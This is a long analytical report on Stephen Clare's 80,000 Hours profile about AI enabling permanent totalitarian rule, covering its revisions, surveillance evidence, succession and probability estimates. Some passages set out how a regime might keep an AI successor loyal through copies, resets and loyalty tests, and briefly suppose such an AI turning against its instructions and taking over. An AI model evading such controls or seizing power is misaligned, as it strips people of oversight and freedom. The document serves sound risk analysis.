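# Stephen Clare's 80,000 Hours profile on AI and stable totalitarianism

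## What the profile is and where it stands now

80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, is a nonprofit registered in England and Wales that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Its most important advice is to work on a very pressing problem, so it ranks the world's problems and publishes "problem profiles", articles that each assess one problem and advise readers whether and how to work on it. In 2024 Stephen Clare wrote one of these profiles, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, on the possibility that a totalitarian regime could last for millennia or for ever. Clare argues that advanced AI could remove the obstacles that have so far kept such regimes short-lived, and that although this outcome is unlikely, some people should spend their careers working to prevent it.

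Before writing this profile, Clare researched war and the long-term future, writing another 80,000 Hours profile, *Great power conflict*, and working at the Forethought Foundation on *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book about future generations by William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Clare now oversees research programmes at GovAI, an AI governance research centre. According to CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), Clare was also a lead writer of the second International AI Safety Report, which came out in February 2026 and draws on more than 100 experts in 30 countries.

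80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* explains the three tests the organisation uses to compare problems. Scale is how many lives a solution would improve, and by how much, over the long run. Neglectedness is the extent to which others have left the best interventions undone. Solvability, or tractability, is whether people can make progress if they try. 80,000 Hours uses these tests to judge how much one more person would add, given what everyone else is already doing. The hundredth person to work on a problem will probably achieve more than the hundred-thousandth, so an enormous problem can rank fairly low if many people already work on it. In October 2024 the organisation moved climate change out of its top group, partly because yearly climate finance had nearly doubled to about $1.27 trillion.

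Clare rates the harm from stable totalitarianism as vast and the problem as highly neglected. But he doubts that one person can do much about the rise and fall of regimes, and he thinks the outcome is less likely than other catastrophes on the list.

### The definitions, and the comparison with extinction

An autocracy is a government in which a few people hold most of the power. Clare treats totalitarianism as a kind of autocracy distinguished by the "complete, enforced subservience of the entire populace to the state". Unlike a totalitarian ruler, an ordinary autocrat may leave people alone as long as they stay out of politics. Since few people willingly accept complete subservience, totalitarian rulers rely on mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology.

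The examples come from the twentieth century and include the Holocaust, the famine in Ukraine, the Great Leap Forward and the Khmer Rouge's murder of about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Clare first puts the combined toll at tens of millions of deaths and "perhaps" over 100 million, but later gives the higher figure without the "perhaps". The lower figure would support his point about how much harm these regimes did within decades equally well.

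Clare defines "stable" less precisely than "totalitarianism". He first describes a regime that lasts "many millennia, or even in perpetuity", but later applies the label to one that survives for "centuries or millennia". A regime that lasted three hundred years would meet only the second description, and would presumably be easier to bring about. The argument depends on the longer reading, because Clare later calls the result as bad as extinction or worse, which is hard to defend for a regime with a foreseeable end.

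The comparison goes back to the philosopher Toby Ord. Clare does not name him, but Benjamin Hilton quotes him at length in an earlier profile, also titled *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2022). In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord's term "existential catastrophe" covers human extinction, but also a society so bad, and so hard to recover from, that humanity loses almost all its potential for a worthy future. Ord calls this an unrecoverable dystopia, and an enforced one if the people who live in it do not want it. He cites the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as a proof of principle, since both grew into imperial superpowers while keeping extreme control over their citizens. He leaves open whether either ruler aimed to rule the whole world, or had the means to build something lasting.

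In the argument Hilton quotes, Ord says a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe without lasting millions of years or being impossible to escape. It counts as one if, when it ends, humanity is much more likely to collapse or go extinct than to recover. A dystopia that leaves all of humanity's chances open is only "a dark age in our story".

This is a better criterion than a count of centuries, but some of Clare's own cases don't clearly meet it. In one, a single large country falls under permanent totalitarian rule while other countries stay free. Clare concedes that "all the value of our future might not be lost" in that case. It would be a horror for everyone inside the country, but it would be as bad as extinction only if the regime could also ruin the future for everyone else. Clare suggests it might do so by shaping how states govern space. The comparison with extinction fully holds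 for a global regime from which humanity could never recover.

The argument that a permanent world tyranny could be worse than extinction depends on the moral premise that people who do not exist yet matter a great deal. Extinction would deprive later generations of whatever good lives they might have had. A permanent tyranny would do the same, and everyone who lived under it would also suffer. 80,000 Hours lists its concern for future generations among the most important and controversial assumptions behind its rankings. A reader who rejects that assumption will judge a regime mainly by what it does to people now alive, so permanence, which separates this problem from ordinary tyranny, will matter much less.

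Clare writes that if AI systems turn out to deserve moral consideration, an oppressive state could make them victims too, by denying them protection and using them in ways that cause suffering. Hilton had already suggested that tyranny over a simulated population might be easier to maintain, since the rulers could reset the simulation to a point before they lost control.

### The argument in three steps

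According to Clare's profile, three things must happen for stable totalitarianism to ruin the whole future. A totalitarian regime must emerge, dominate the world or at least a substantial part of it, and entrench itself, which means removing whatever could end or change its rule.

Clare easily shows that totalitarian regimes can emerge, since some exist today. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half of the world's countries as autocratic. A fifth are closed autocracies, whose citizens cannot vote for party leaders or legislators. Democracy has spread enormously since the early nineteenth century, but the world is slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago. These figures count autocracies, which by Clare's own definition are a much wider class than totalitarian states. They show how many countries might become totalitarian, but give little evidence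 of how often that happens. However, a single totalitarian regime in the wrong place would be enough for Clare's argument.

Domination could come about by force or by capture. A state with a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in technology or force large enough to overpower all its rivals, could conquer them or threaten them into submission. Or totalitarian leaders could take over an already powerful government, either one of today's great powers or a future world government. Clare suspects that totalitarianism is most likely to shape the long-term future through the capture of a great power. This wouldn't require conquering the world, and there is a precedent, since the Nazis gained much of their power simply by gaining control of Germany.

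No totalitarian regime has so far managed to entrench itself. Clare attributes these failures to some mixture of foreign enemies, resistance at home and the succession problem, which is the tendency of a regime to liberalise or collapse after its leader dies or steps down. He suggests that AI might remove all three obstacles by giving one state an unbeatable military lead, exposing dissidents before they can organise, and continuing to pursue a dictator's goals after the dictator's death. He does not present any of this as probable, and he notes that new technology could also help resistance movements share information.

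All three steps have to happen, so doubt about any one of them is a reason to doubt the whole scenario. Clare ranks the problem below the organisation's highest priorities for this reason, writing that the path there "involves multiple unlikely steps". But the steps are connected. A regime that already governs a great power and leads the world in AI has gone much of the way towards domination, and the same technology would help it stay in power.

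### From the 2022 version to the present list

Before 80,000 Hours had a profile on the topic, Arden Koehler, who worked there, covered it in a section of a June 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Hilton's profile followed on 23 September 2022. Its audio version was about nine minutes long, compared with forty for Clare's, and 80,000 Hours labelled the profile's depth "exploratory".

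Hilton relied mainly on "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 essay by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or because new leaders loosened control, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. He attributed this loosening to news of life in freer countries, which showed people an alternative and gave them a reason to want it. He therefore feared a single world government, because people living under it would have no other country to compare it with. Hilton also warned about better surveillance and lie detection, mentioned AI fairly briefly, and asked others to analyse and test Caplan's argument.

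Clare's replacement profile moved AI to the centre. Hilton had defined stable totalitarianism as a global regime, whereas Clare also counted a single entrenched great power. Caplan had worried that dictators would solve the succession problem with technology that let them live longer. Clare worried more about an AI system that would keep the regime going without them.

Both versions have the same rating, "sometimes recommended", which 80,000 Hours used for problems that could be among the best to work on but offered fewer good openings than its top priorities.

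Clare's article first appeared in June 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *All articles*, the site's archive. The feed of the organisation's audio narrations, which lists the piece as Clare (2024), *Stable totalitarianism*, gives the day as 19 June. In an August newsletter, 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*, Clare called the article "new", which could suggest a later publication date. On 29 October the organisation posted a revised text to the Effective Altruism Forum and said it had already updated the article in response to feedback. The revised text gives a far higher probability than the one Althaus had quoted from Clare's article in *David Althaus's Shortform*.

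In October 2024, 80,000 Hours updated its problem rankings, demoting climate change and creating a category called "emerging challenges" for problems that might prove extremely pressing but about which much was still uncertain. It put stable totalitarianism there, alongside space governance and the moral status of digital minds. 80,000 Hours warned that people who took up these problems would find few jobs and might have to work out their own career paths. It also said that AI safety had been in a similar position about a decade earlier, and that its pioneers had been unusually influential because nobody else was working on it.

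The profile kept that place for less than a year. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) and published a profile on AI-enabled power grabs. For a time, 80,000 Hours listed both profiles as emerging challenges. On 26 June, its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) put power grabs near the top and dropped stable totalitarianism from the main ranking.

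80,000 Hours explained that the old profile "covered similar ground", but that it wanted an article about the specific scenarios it thought most likely to be severe and urgent, those in which people use AI to concentrate power. It was also worried about small groups gaining dangerous amounts of control in ways that "don't amount to 'totalitarianism' in the traditional sense". For example, if the heads of an AI company gained unchecked power over a country and left its citizens free to worship, travel and read as they liked, the new framing would cover their rule, though Clare's definition would not.

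80,000 Hours did not retract Clare's argument in that explanation or say the risk was smaller than he had thought. If anything, it became more concerned about people using AI to seize power, moving the issue from a speculative category to nearly the top of its list. It was still unsure how likely or severe power grabs would be. It thought work on them might matter even more than work on AI takeover, but also that the issue might turn out to be less pressing as more people looked into it.

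The organisation updated the newer profile in October 2025, and it is now titled "Extreme power concentration". *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration* describes the risk that AI lets a small group of people "amass huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". Permanence was part of the definition of stable totalitarianism, but is now treated as something that might make matters worse. According to the current list, small groups or authoritarian leaders could entrench their rule, "potentially with little chance of recovery".

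In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours site menu listed seven core problems, with extreme power concentration second after loss of control over AI, and six emerging priorities. Stable totalitarianism was in neither group, although space governance and digital minds, which were listed with it in 2024, were still among the emerging priorities. The full problem page also has a lower section for profiles that "relate to the areas above but offer different framings". That description fits the reasons 80,000 Hours gave for replacing Clare's profile. His article remains online, and the site's archive still has "Totalitarianism" as a topic.

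The newer framing now shapes the organisation's other work. In its first debate, *Will AI take power*, 80,000 Hours asked two researchers whether people should fear misaligned AI more than a small group of humans using AI to seize power. Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, thought AI takeover was both more likely and worse. Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, considered human power grabs a comparable risk that deserved far more attention. He favoured a pause in AI development but warned that a badly designed one could let a president decide case by case which new models to approve, and so allow one that was helpful only to that president. Clare had raised a similar worry in 2024 about global institutions that states might set up to control dangerous technology.

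## Judging whether AI could make a regime permanent

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years. Clare's profile lists the Soviets as ruling for 79 years, though 1917 to 1991 is only 74. North Korea's Kim dynasty has lasted 78 years so far. A permanent regime would have to escape external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem, the three forces Clare blames for these failures. AI would have to help with each in a different way, and the evidence that it could is much stronger for some than for others.

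### External competition

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, the Japanese Empire and the Khmer Rouge regime. Clare worries that a state with much better AI than its rivals would no longer have to fear this. Its AI could process battlefield data, pick targets and coordinate large numbers of soldiers or autonomous weapons faster than any enemy. It could also speed up research, so that the state kept inventing better weapons before other countries could match the last ones. Clare thinks this could make one country stronger than the rest of the world combined, so that threats alone might get other governments to hand over critical systems. Once dominant, the state could watch for anyone developing technology that might threaten it and attack them early.

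Clare's main precedent is the Gulf War of 1991, in which American precision-guided weapons and computing power overwhelmed Iraq. The war shows how much a technological lead can matter in battle, but Iraq was a medium-sized country without nuclear weapons, and the victors left Saddam Hussein in power. Controlling other great powers indefinitely would be much harder, because a nuclear-armed state could threaten devastating retaliation even while losing. The largest empires also fell well short of ruling the world. The Mongols governed about 30% of its people and the British about a quarter. Communist regimes governed about a third in the mid-1980s, but they were separate states, and some were hostile to each other.

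The leading state would also have to keep its lead. In one of Clare's scenarios, a dictator who didn't invent the crucial technology buys, copies or steals it. If that is easy, the leading state's rivals can do it too. Clare suggests that AI might favor cyber defenders in the long run but attackers during the transition. The leading state might therefore have only a short time to turn its advantage into control. The claim that a lead in AI would become a lasting military lead is still a forecast, and the Gulf War is weak evidence for it.

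Clare expects strong resistance from abroad, because a stable totalitarian superpower would be bad for everyone else, giving most governments a reason to oppose it. David Althaus, who has written with Tobias Baumann about the risks from malevolent leaders, is less sure. He points out that autocracies often cooperate, as Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan did, and he thinks Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela have formed a loose alliance. He guesses that autocracies account for 20 to 25% of the world economy, and suggests that a coalition of them might control a similar share of humanity's future. Whether the arrangement lasted would depend on whether new technology favoured attack or defence, and on how much other countries would sacrifice to stop oppression abroad.

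The historical record is mixed. The Axis powers lost to a larger coalition, and Hitler invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after making a pact with Stalin. Althaus allows that his point might not apply to strictly totalitarian regimes. Still, a regime can survive without conquering its enemies if they leave it alone, as North Korea's have done since 1953. So a regime might escape external competition more easily than Clare's discussion of world conquest suggests. The world would still be divided, though, and people under the regime could find out how others live, which Caplan thought had loosened communist rule.

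### Internal resistance

Clare says that rival political groups or popular resistance can undermine totalitarian leaders, but he doesn't name a totalitarian regime that fell mainly because of either. He is more specific about how AI could help a ruler. Surveillance could expose organisers before they gain a following. Automated enforcement could replace the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse orders. Governments already use AI for surveillance, so there is some evidence about how well it works.

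The most careful study, *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), examined police purchases of facial-recognition AI in China's prefectures, the administrative level below the province. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* reports that the researchers used records of 9,267 incidents of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts. They found that police bought more of this AI in the three months after local unrest. It is therefore hard to tell whether the AI works, because the places that buy the most also tend to have the most unrest.

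Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using weather data to predict when unrest was likely. They found that protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in the combined stock cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other parts of local government had no such effect, so the result probably isn't just a sign that well-run places buy more technology.

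This is good evidence that facial recognition helps police suppress protest, with some limits. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI each prefecture owns is not random, and the result is only borderline significant in the simplest version of the analysis. Most local protests also pose little threat to the national government. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. But they did find that state spending on political control also helped the industry that supplies the tools, a cycle that could matter more over time. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest were making about 49% more software products two years later, including commercial ones.

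AI surveillance has worked less well for the government in Iran. After the protests of 2022, it installed AI cameras in the streets to catch women who broke the hijab law. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that women kept defying the law. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the revolution of 1979. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras failed to prevent an uprising, but enough armed men obeyed orders to crush it. This is a reason to worry less about surveillance and more about automated enforcement, since a government with autonomous weapons would not need those men to obey.

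Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that some limits on surveillance are permanent, and that a perfect police state is therefore "mathematically out of reach". Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99% of the time. It will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursue everyone on the list, they waste their time and make new enemies, but if they raise the threshold for suspicion, they miss real opponents.

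That conclusion is too strong. If the system were right 99.999% of the time, it would flag only about ten innocent people, and a second AI system could investigate them at little expense. A regime can also survive many false alarms, as Stalin's did when his police arrested enormous numbers of innocent people. False alarms do more harm to a government that depends on public support or has few police, but automated enforcement would make public support and police numbers matter less. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing on how people react to surveillance. Citizens switch to coded language or leave their phones at home, and local officials report whatever their superiors want to hear. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect and only needs to identify or follow that person.

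The political scientist Eddie Yang also argues that a repressive state has little honest speech on which to train an AI censor, because frightened people hide their opinions. He tested this in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using an AI experiment and censorship data from China. The AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises, when the government would need it most. Collecting more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem.

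*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how censorship and propaganda affect AI built in democracies, while open debate in democracies provides useful material for repressive AI. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) explains that a government that has removed subversive writing from its own internet can collect examples from countries that allow it. This suggests that a regime that took over the whole world would have no free country left to learn from, and its old data would become less useful as people found new ways to express dissent. The problem mostly concerns speech, however, because a camera can recognise a face or follow a car whether or not the person is being honest.

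There is much less evidence on automated enforcement, because no government has yet replaced its army or police with machines. Clare notes that military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought tyrannical, and that autonomous weapons would remove this check. China still relies heavily on people. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. In the prefectures that Beraja and colleagues studied, police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of new recruits took desk jobs. So AI has replaced some patrol officers, but the departments still need people willing to act on what it finds.

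*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which Clare recommends on whether a ruler could keep control permanently, makes the most detailed case that a regime could do without human soldiers, officials and workers. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A ruler with enough of these systems could use them to command the military, run the administration and produce energy and goods, so strikes and mutinies would no longer threaten the regime. The ruler could even assign an AI to watch each citizen. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year to watch one person constantly. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade like that would bring the cost down to between about $300 and $15,000 a year. At $15,000 per person, most countries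 still couldn't afford to watch everybody, but AI might also make them much richer.

### Succession

Some rulers have tried to avoid the succession problem by prolonging their lives. Clare mentions Chinese emperors who took immortality potions, and Kim Il-Sung, who received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink. However, Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

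Clare's example of a failed succession is the Soviet Union, which collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took over. He briefly describes how an AI successor could prevent this. The ruler would give an AI control of the military, surveillance and cybersecurity, make many copies of it, protect them with error-correcting software and order the AI to move to new machines as the old ones wear out. Finnveden and colleagues explain how each part might work.

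The ruler would first have to record their goals in enough detail to cover situations they had never imagined. Written instructions can't do this well. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. An AI could question the ruler about thousands of difficult cases and learn to predict the answers. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, the regime could keep a copy of the ruler's mind and consult it.

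The regime would then need to protect this record from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the majority version when they disagree. If each of three copies has a one in a thousand chance of an error in a particular piece of data, and the errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is about three in a million. More copies would reduce it further. Keeping them in different parts of the world would prevent a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

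Error correction keeps stored data the same, but an AI governing a changing world would have to keep learning, and what it learned might alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. For important decisions, the regime could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask what to do. It could regularly reset the AIs that do everyday work, have others supervise them and test their loyalty in simulated crises. If some line of argument kept changing the AIs' goals, the regime could ban it, and if necessary stop philosophical or technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues think such a regime could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it had enough power to suppress its rivals.

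The plan depends on the AI adopting the intended goals and keeping them. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure this, and they are less confident about this part of their argument than about storing information or suppressing rivals. They think a dictator would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. Human-level AI would be enough, and a ruler without competitors could test it slowly and expensively. The AI's values would only have to be close to the ruler's, since the alternative is to trust generations of human successors. If the AI turned against its instructions, the dictator's plan would fail, but the AI might take over and leave people no freer.

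*AGI and Lock-in* also assumes that the regime already dominates the world, which limits how far its argument supports Clare's. A regime that had captured a single great power, the route he considers most likely, would still have rivals. It couldn't stop technological progress without falling behind them, or spend decades testing its AI while they used theirs. The paper therefore makes a much better case that a world government could last forever than that a single country's regime could.

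A ruler might also be afraid to build such a successor. Most autocrats avoid naming an heir because an heir could gather supporters and take over early, as Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor explain in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* An AI that controlled the army would create a similar danger, since the engineers who built it could secretly make it loyal to themselves.

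The same two political scientists, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, found in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that leaders' deaths usually don't endanger their regimes. Among all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012, the regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, such as through coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. The people around a dead dictator usually want to keep their privileges, so they unite behind someone new. When a death did bring down a regime, another autocracy replaced it 70% of the time. After the leader's death, 22% of regimes built around one person collapsed, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions.

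These figures weaken Clare's claim about succession, but they measure something slightly different. Good Authority counts a regime as intact if the same group remains in power under the same rules. By that standard, the Soviet regime survived Stalin's death, although Khrushchev made it much less brutal. It also lasted more than five years after Chernenko's death in 1985 brought Gorbachev to power. Clare's claim also covers this kind of softening, which may take longer than five years to have its full effect.

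Sudden deaths seem to matter more. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 298 serious assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. Whether a bullet hits is largely a matter of luck, so they could compare countries whose leaders died with similar countries whose leaders survived. According to NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Some of that gap may arise because autocrats who survive crack down on the opposition. But the effect was still visible a decade later, so who is in charge can matter a great deal.

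A regime that lasted for millennia would also have to survive many more leaders' deaths than any regime in these studies. The autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, so a thousand years of such reigns would involve about sixty successions. If each succession carried only a 6% chance of collapse, the regime would have about a 2% chance of surviving them all. The true chance could be higher, because a regime that had managed ten successions would probably have become better at them.

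## Estimating how likely it is

Clare has published two estimates of the chance of stable totalitarianism, and the second is about a hundred times the first. For each estimate, he multiplied three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

Clare's original estimate survives in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter quoted it to dispute it. Clare gave a 10% chance that someone would ever invent an AI system that gave its owner a decisive advantage over rivals. He gave a 3% chance that a totalitarian state would invent it first, or that the first state to invent it would become totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state could use AI to entrench its rule forever. Multiplying these gives 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000, which Clare rounded to 1 in 30,000.

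In the revised text, Clare estimates the risk "over roughly the next century". He gives a 25% chance that new technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. Multiplied together, these come to 0.31%, or 1 in 320. Clare rounds this to 0.3% first, so he gives 1 in 330.

| | First version | Current version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10%: someone invents an AI system that gives its owner a decisive edge | 25%: future technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment technically possible | 2.5 times |
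| Attempt | 3%: a totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to use the technology to entrench their rule | 8.3 times |
| Success | 1%: the state can use AI to entrench its rule for ever | 5%: they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule | 5 times |
| Total | 0.003% | 0.31% | 104 times |

Clare changed the questions as well as his estimates. The chance of an attempt rose the most, but he used to ask whether a totalitarian state would win a race and now asks whether anyone will try. He also moved the decisive advantage from the technology step to the success step, which should have lowered the chance of success because a ruler now has to gain the advantage as well as keep power. But he now estimates the chance of success assuming that entrenchment is technically possible, which he didn't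 do before. So the fivefold rise doesn't mean that he became five times more confident that a regime could last.

The current version also covers only about a century, whereas the first allowed for AI invented at any point in the future. Clare's estimate for the same period therefore rose at least a hundredfold.

The two versions are easy to confuse because 0.3% appears in both. In the original, this was the chance of a totalitarian regime with unprecedented power, whether or not the regime lasted. The figure is now the chance of a permanent one.

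### Objections to the first figure

The commenter who copied out the calculation agreed with most of the article but thought 1 in 30,000 was far too low. They questioned whether a totalitarian state would need a decisive edge in AI from the outset, and whether one could grow out of a democracy or a corporation. They also asked what justified putting the chance of permanent rule at only 1%.

The question about democracies was partly unfair, since Clare had allowed for a country that turned totalitarian after inventing the system. But he had left out companies, and regimes that got the technology from someone else. The 1% is harder to defend, because no past regime had anything like this technology and so we can't use history to judge whether 1% is a better guess than 10%.

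The revision deals with much of this. It now considers any "leader or group" seizing power, no longer requires anyone to invent the technology first, and gives a higher chance of success. 80,000 Hours mentioned "feedback" without naming anyone, so it is unclear whether Clare was answering this commenter, or Althaus, who also thought the danger was greater. Clare does not seem to have replied publicly to either critic, and other readers may have made the same points in private.

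In the August 2024 80,000 Hours newsletter, Clare put the chance at "much less than 1%". That is consistent with either figure, so it doesn't show when he changed his mind.

A hundredfold revision in little more than four months shows how weakly the evidence constrains these numbers. Clare says he is "pretty uncertain" about all of them and invites readers to try their own. The true total would be 0.04% if all three current figures were double what they should be, and 2.5% if all three were half what they should be.

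### Testing the current figure

The 25% for technology looks low if the latest AI forecasts are right. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it sooner than his co-authors, had previously given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecast after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' views that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

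If these forecasts are right, much of the risk that Clare spreads over a century could come in the next decade or two. But even complete certainty about the technology would only quadruple his total, to 1.25%. The forecasts are about when AI will become very capable. A very capable AI might still not stay loyal to a dead ruler, and its arrival date doesn't show whether other countries would manage to stop a dictator from using it.

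The 25% estimate for an attempt also seems low. Clare counts 91 democracies, which leaves nearly ninety autocracies. Suppose each of these had just a 1% chance, over a century, of producing a ruler who tried to make the regime permanent. If the chances were independent, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 60%. For that to be 25%, each country's chance would have to be about 0.3%. Rulers have already tried to prolong their lives with elixirs and blood transfusions, and they would presumably be more eager to try a method that worked.

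Raising the chance of an attempt to 80% would bring the total to 1%. However, the higher figure would include attempts by small, weak states, which would probably fail more often, so the chance of success should also be lower.

The 5% estimate for success has a more serious problem, because success here requires the regime to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. The current 80,000 Hours profile describes four ways stable totalitarianism could come about, and only one clearly needs such an advantage over other countries. In that one, a government with unbeatable AI dominates the world. In the other three, international institutions set up to manage global risks could drift towards totalitarianism, someone could use AI to overthrow a democracy from within, or a government could entrench its rule in one large country using technology that others had invented.

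Taken literally, Clare's calculation leaves out some of the cases that worry him most, since he thinks the capture of a great power may be the most likely route to stable totalitarianism. He might have meant an advantage over the ruler's rivals at home, but elsewhere in the profile a decisive advantage means one state's lead over the rest of the world.

Dropping the requirement can only raise the chance of success, because it counts regimes that succeed without the advantage as well as those that succeed with it. How much to raise it is a guess. If the chance of success is 10%, the total doubles to about 0.6%. If it is 20%, the total is 1.25%, or 1 in 80. Anything above 16% takes the total past 1%. This matters because Clare says low probability is the only reason the problem might not be among the most important in the world. A reader who is certain about the technology and puts the chance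 of success at 20% would get a total of 5%.

There is little evidence for a figure as high as 20%, because the strongest argument that a totalitarian regime would be permanent assumes it has no rivals left. Clare set the figure at 5% partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so his estimate also depends on what other governments do.

A higher total would not make the problem proportionately worse either, since losing one country is a smaller loss than losing the whole world. Suppose the regime permanently ruled a country with a fifth of the world's people, and the country's share of the future matched its share of the population. A 1.25% chance of this would be an expected loss of 0.25% of the future. That is slightly less than the expected loss from a 0.31% chance that a regime ruled everyone, though the first figure excludes any harm the regime did abroad.

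### Althaus's different question

Althaus agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future. But he thinks there may be a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial share of it and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely. He admits he hasn't thought much about the number.

Althaus's outcome is easier to reach than Clare's because the share could be small and a fanatical regime would count even if it didn't meet Clare's definition of totalitarianism. But the regime would also have to cause suffering on an enormous scale, and Althaus accepts that some entrenched autocracies might cause fairly little. Someone could therefore accept both his 1% estimate and Clare's original estimate of 1 in 30,000 without contradiction.

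Althaus includes fanatics because some of them might want other people to suffer. In a pilot survey he ran, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. But agreeing with a statement in a survey is very different from acting on it, and few of those people will ever run a state. A later essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It focuses on fanaticism rather than totalitarianism partly because what rulers want for its own sake may matter most once they have superintelligent AI. Clare's calculation doesn't account for what rulers want, since it treats every permanent regime as the same outcome, however cruel or mild.

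### Caplan's 5%

The other estimate in Clare's profile comes from Caplan, who gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2008 that such a government was probably more likely than most people thought, but told readers not to lose sleep over it.

Caplan's estimate depends heavily on how many countries there are. He lowers the chance to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall during the thousand years, and raises it to 25% if only one country is left. He thinks cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality traits would lower the chance to 3% if people had reproductive freedom, but raise it to 10% under extensive government regulation, presumably because the state could then select for obedience.

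A world government more or less requires the number of countries to fall to one. If the chance of lasting totalitarianism would then be 25%, an overall chance of 5% implies that Caplan put the chance of a single world state at about one in five. He was not thinking mainly of AI. In the 2008 post, he listed it among threats that were not clearly more dangerous to him or his readers than air travel.

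Caplan's 5% over a thousand years and Clare's 0.3% measure different things, although they look close when Caplan's is converted at a constant rate to about 0.5% a century. Caplan counts only world governments, so a great power that entrenched itself while other countries stayed free would not qualify. Clare's regime also has to last longer, for many millennia or for ever rather than a thousand years. There is also no reason to expect a constant rate. The number of countries would probably take centuries to fall to one, whereas Clare is worried about a technology that could arrive much sooner.

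Caplan's reasoning also gives some reason to doubt that one country could stay totalitarian while others were free. On Econlib (2005), he pointed out that if such a regime lets its future leaders learn about the outside world, they may lose faith in the system, but if it doesn't, the country will fall behind its rivals. An AI successor would avoid this problem only if it could keep learning from abroad without changing its goals.

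### Many countries over many centuries

A draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum extends the one-country route, arguing that each free country faces its own continuing risk of permanent capture. If that risk were 1% per century, a country would have about a 10% chance of capture within a thousand years and a 63% chance within ten thousand. If no captured country ever escaped, the number of captured countries could only rise, and eventually every country would be totalitarian.

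This conclusion holds only if captured countries can never escape. If they had a 10% chance of freeing themselves each century, the share under totalitarian rule would settle at about 9%, since at that point as many countries would be escaping as falling. With a 50% chance, it would settle at about 2%. No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century, so the escape rate has been high so far. The argument assumes that AI could reduce it to zero, which is the point in dispute.

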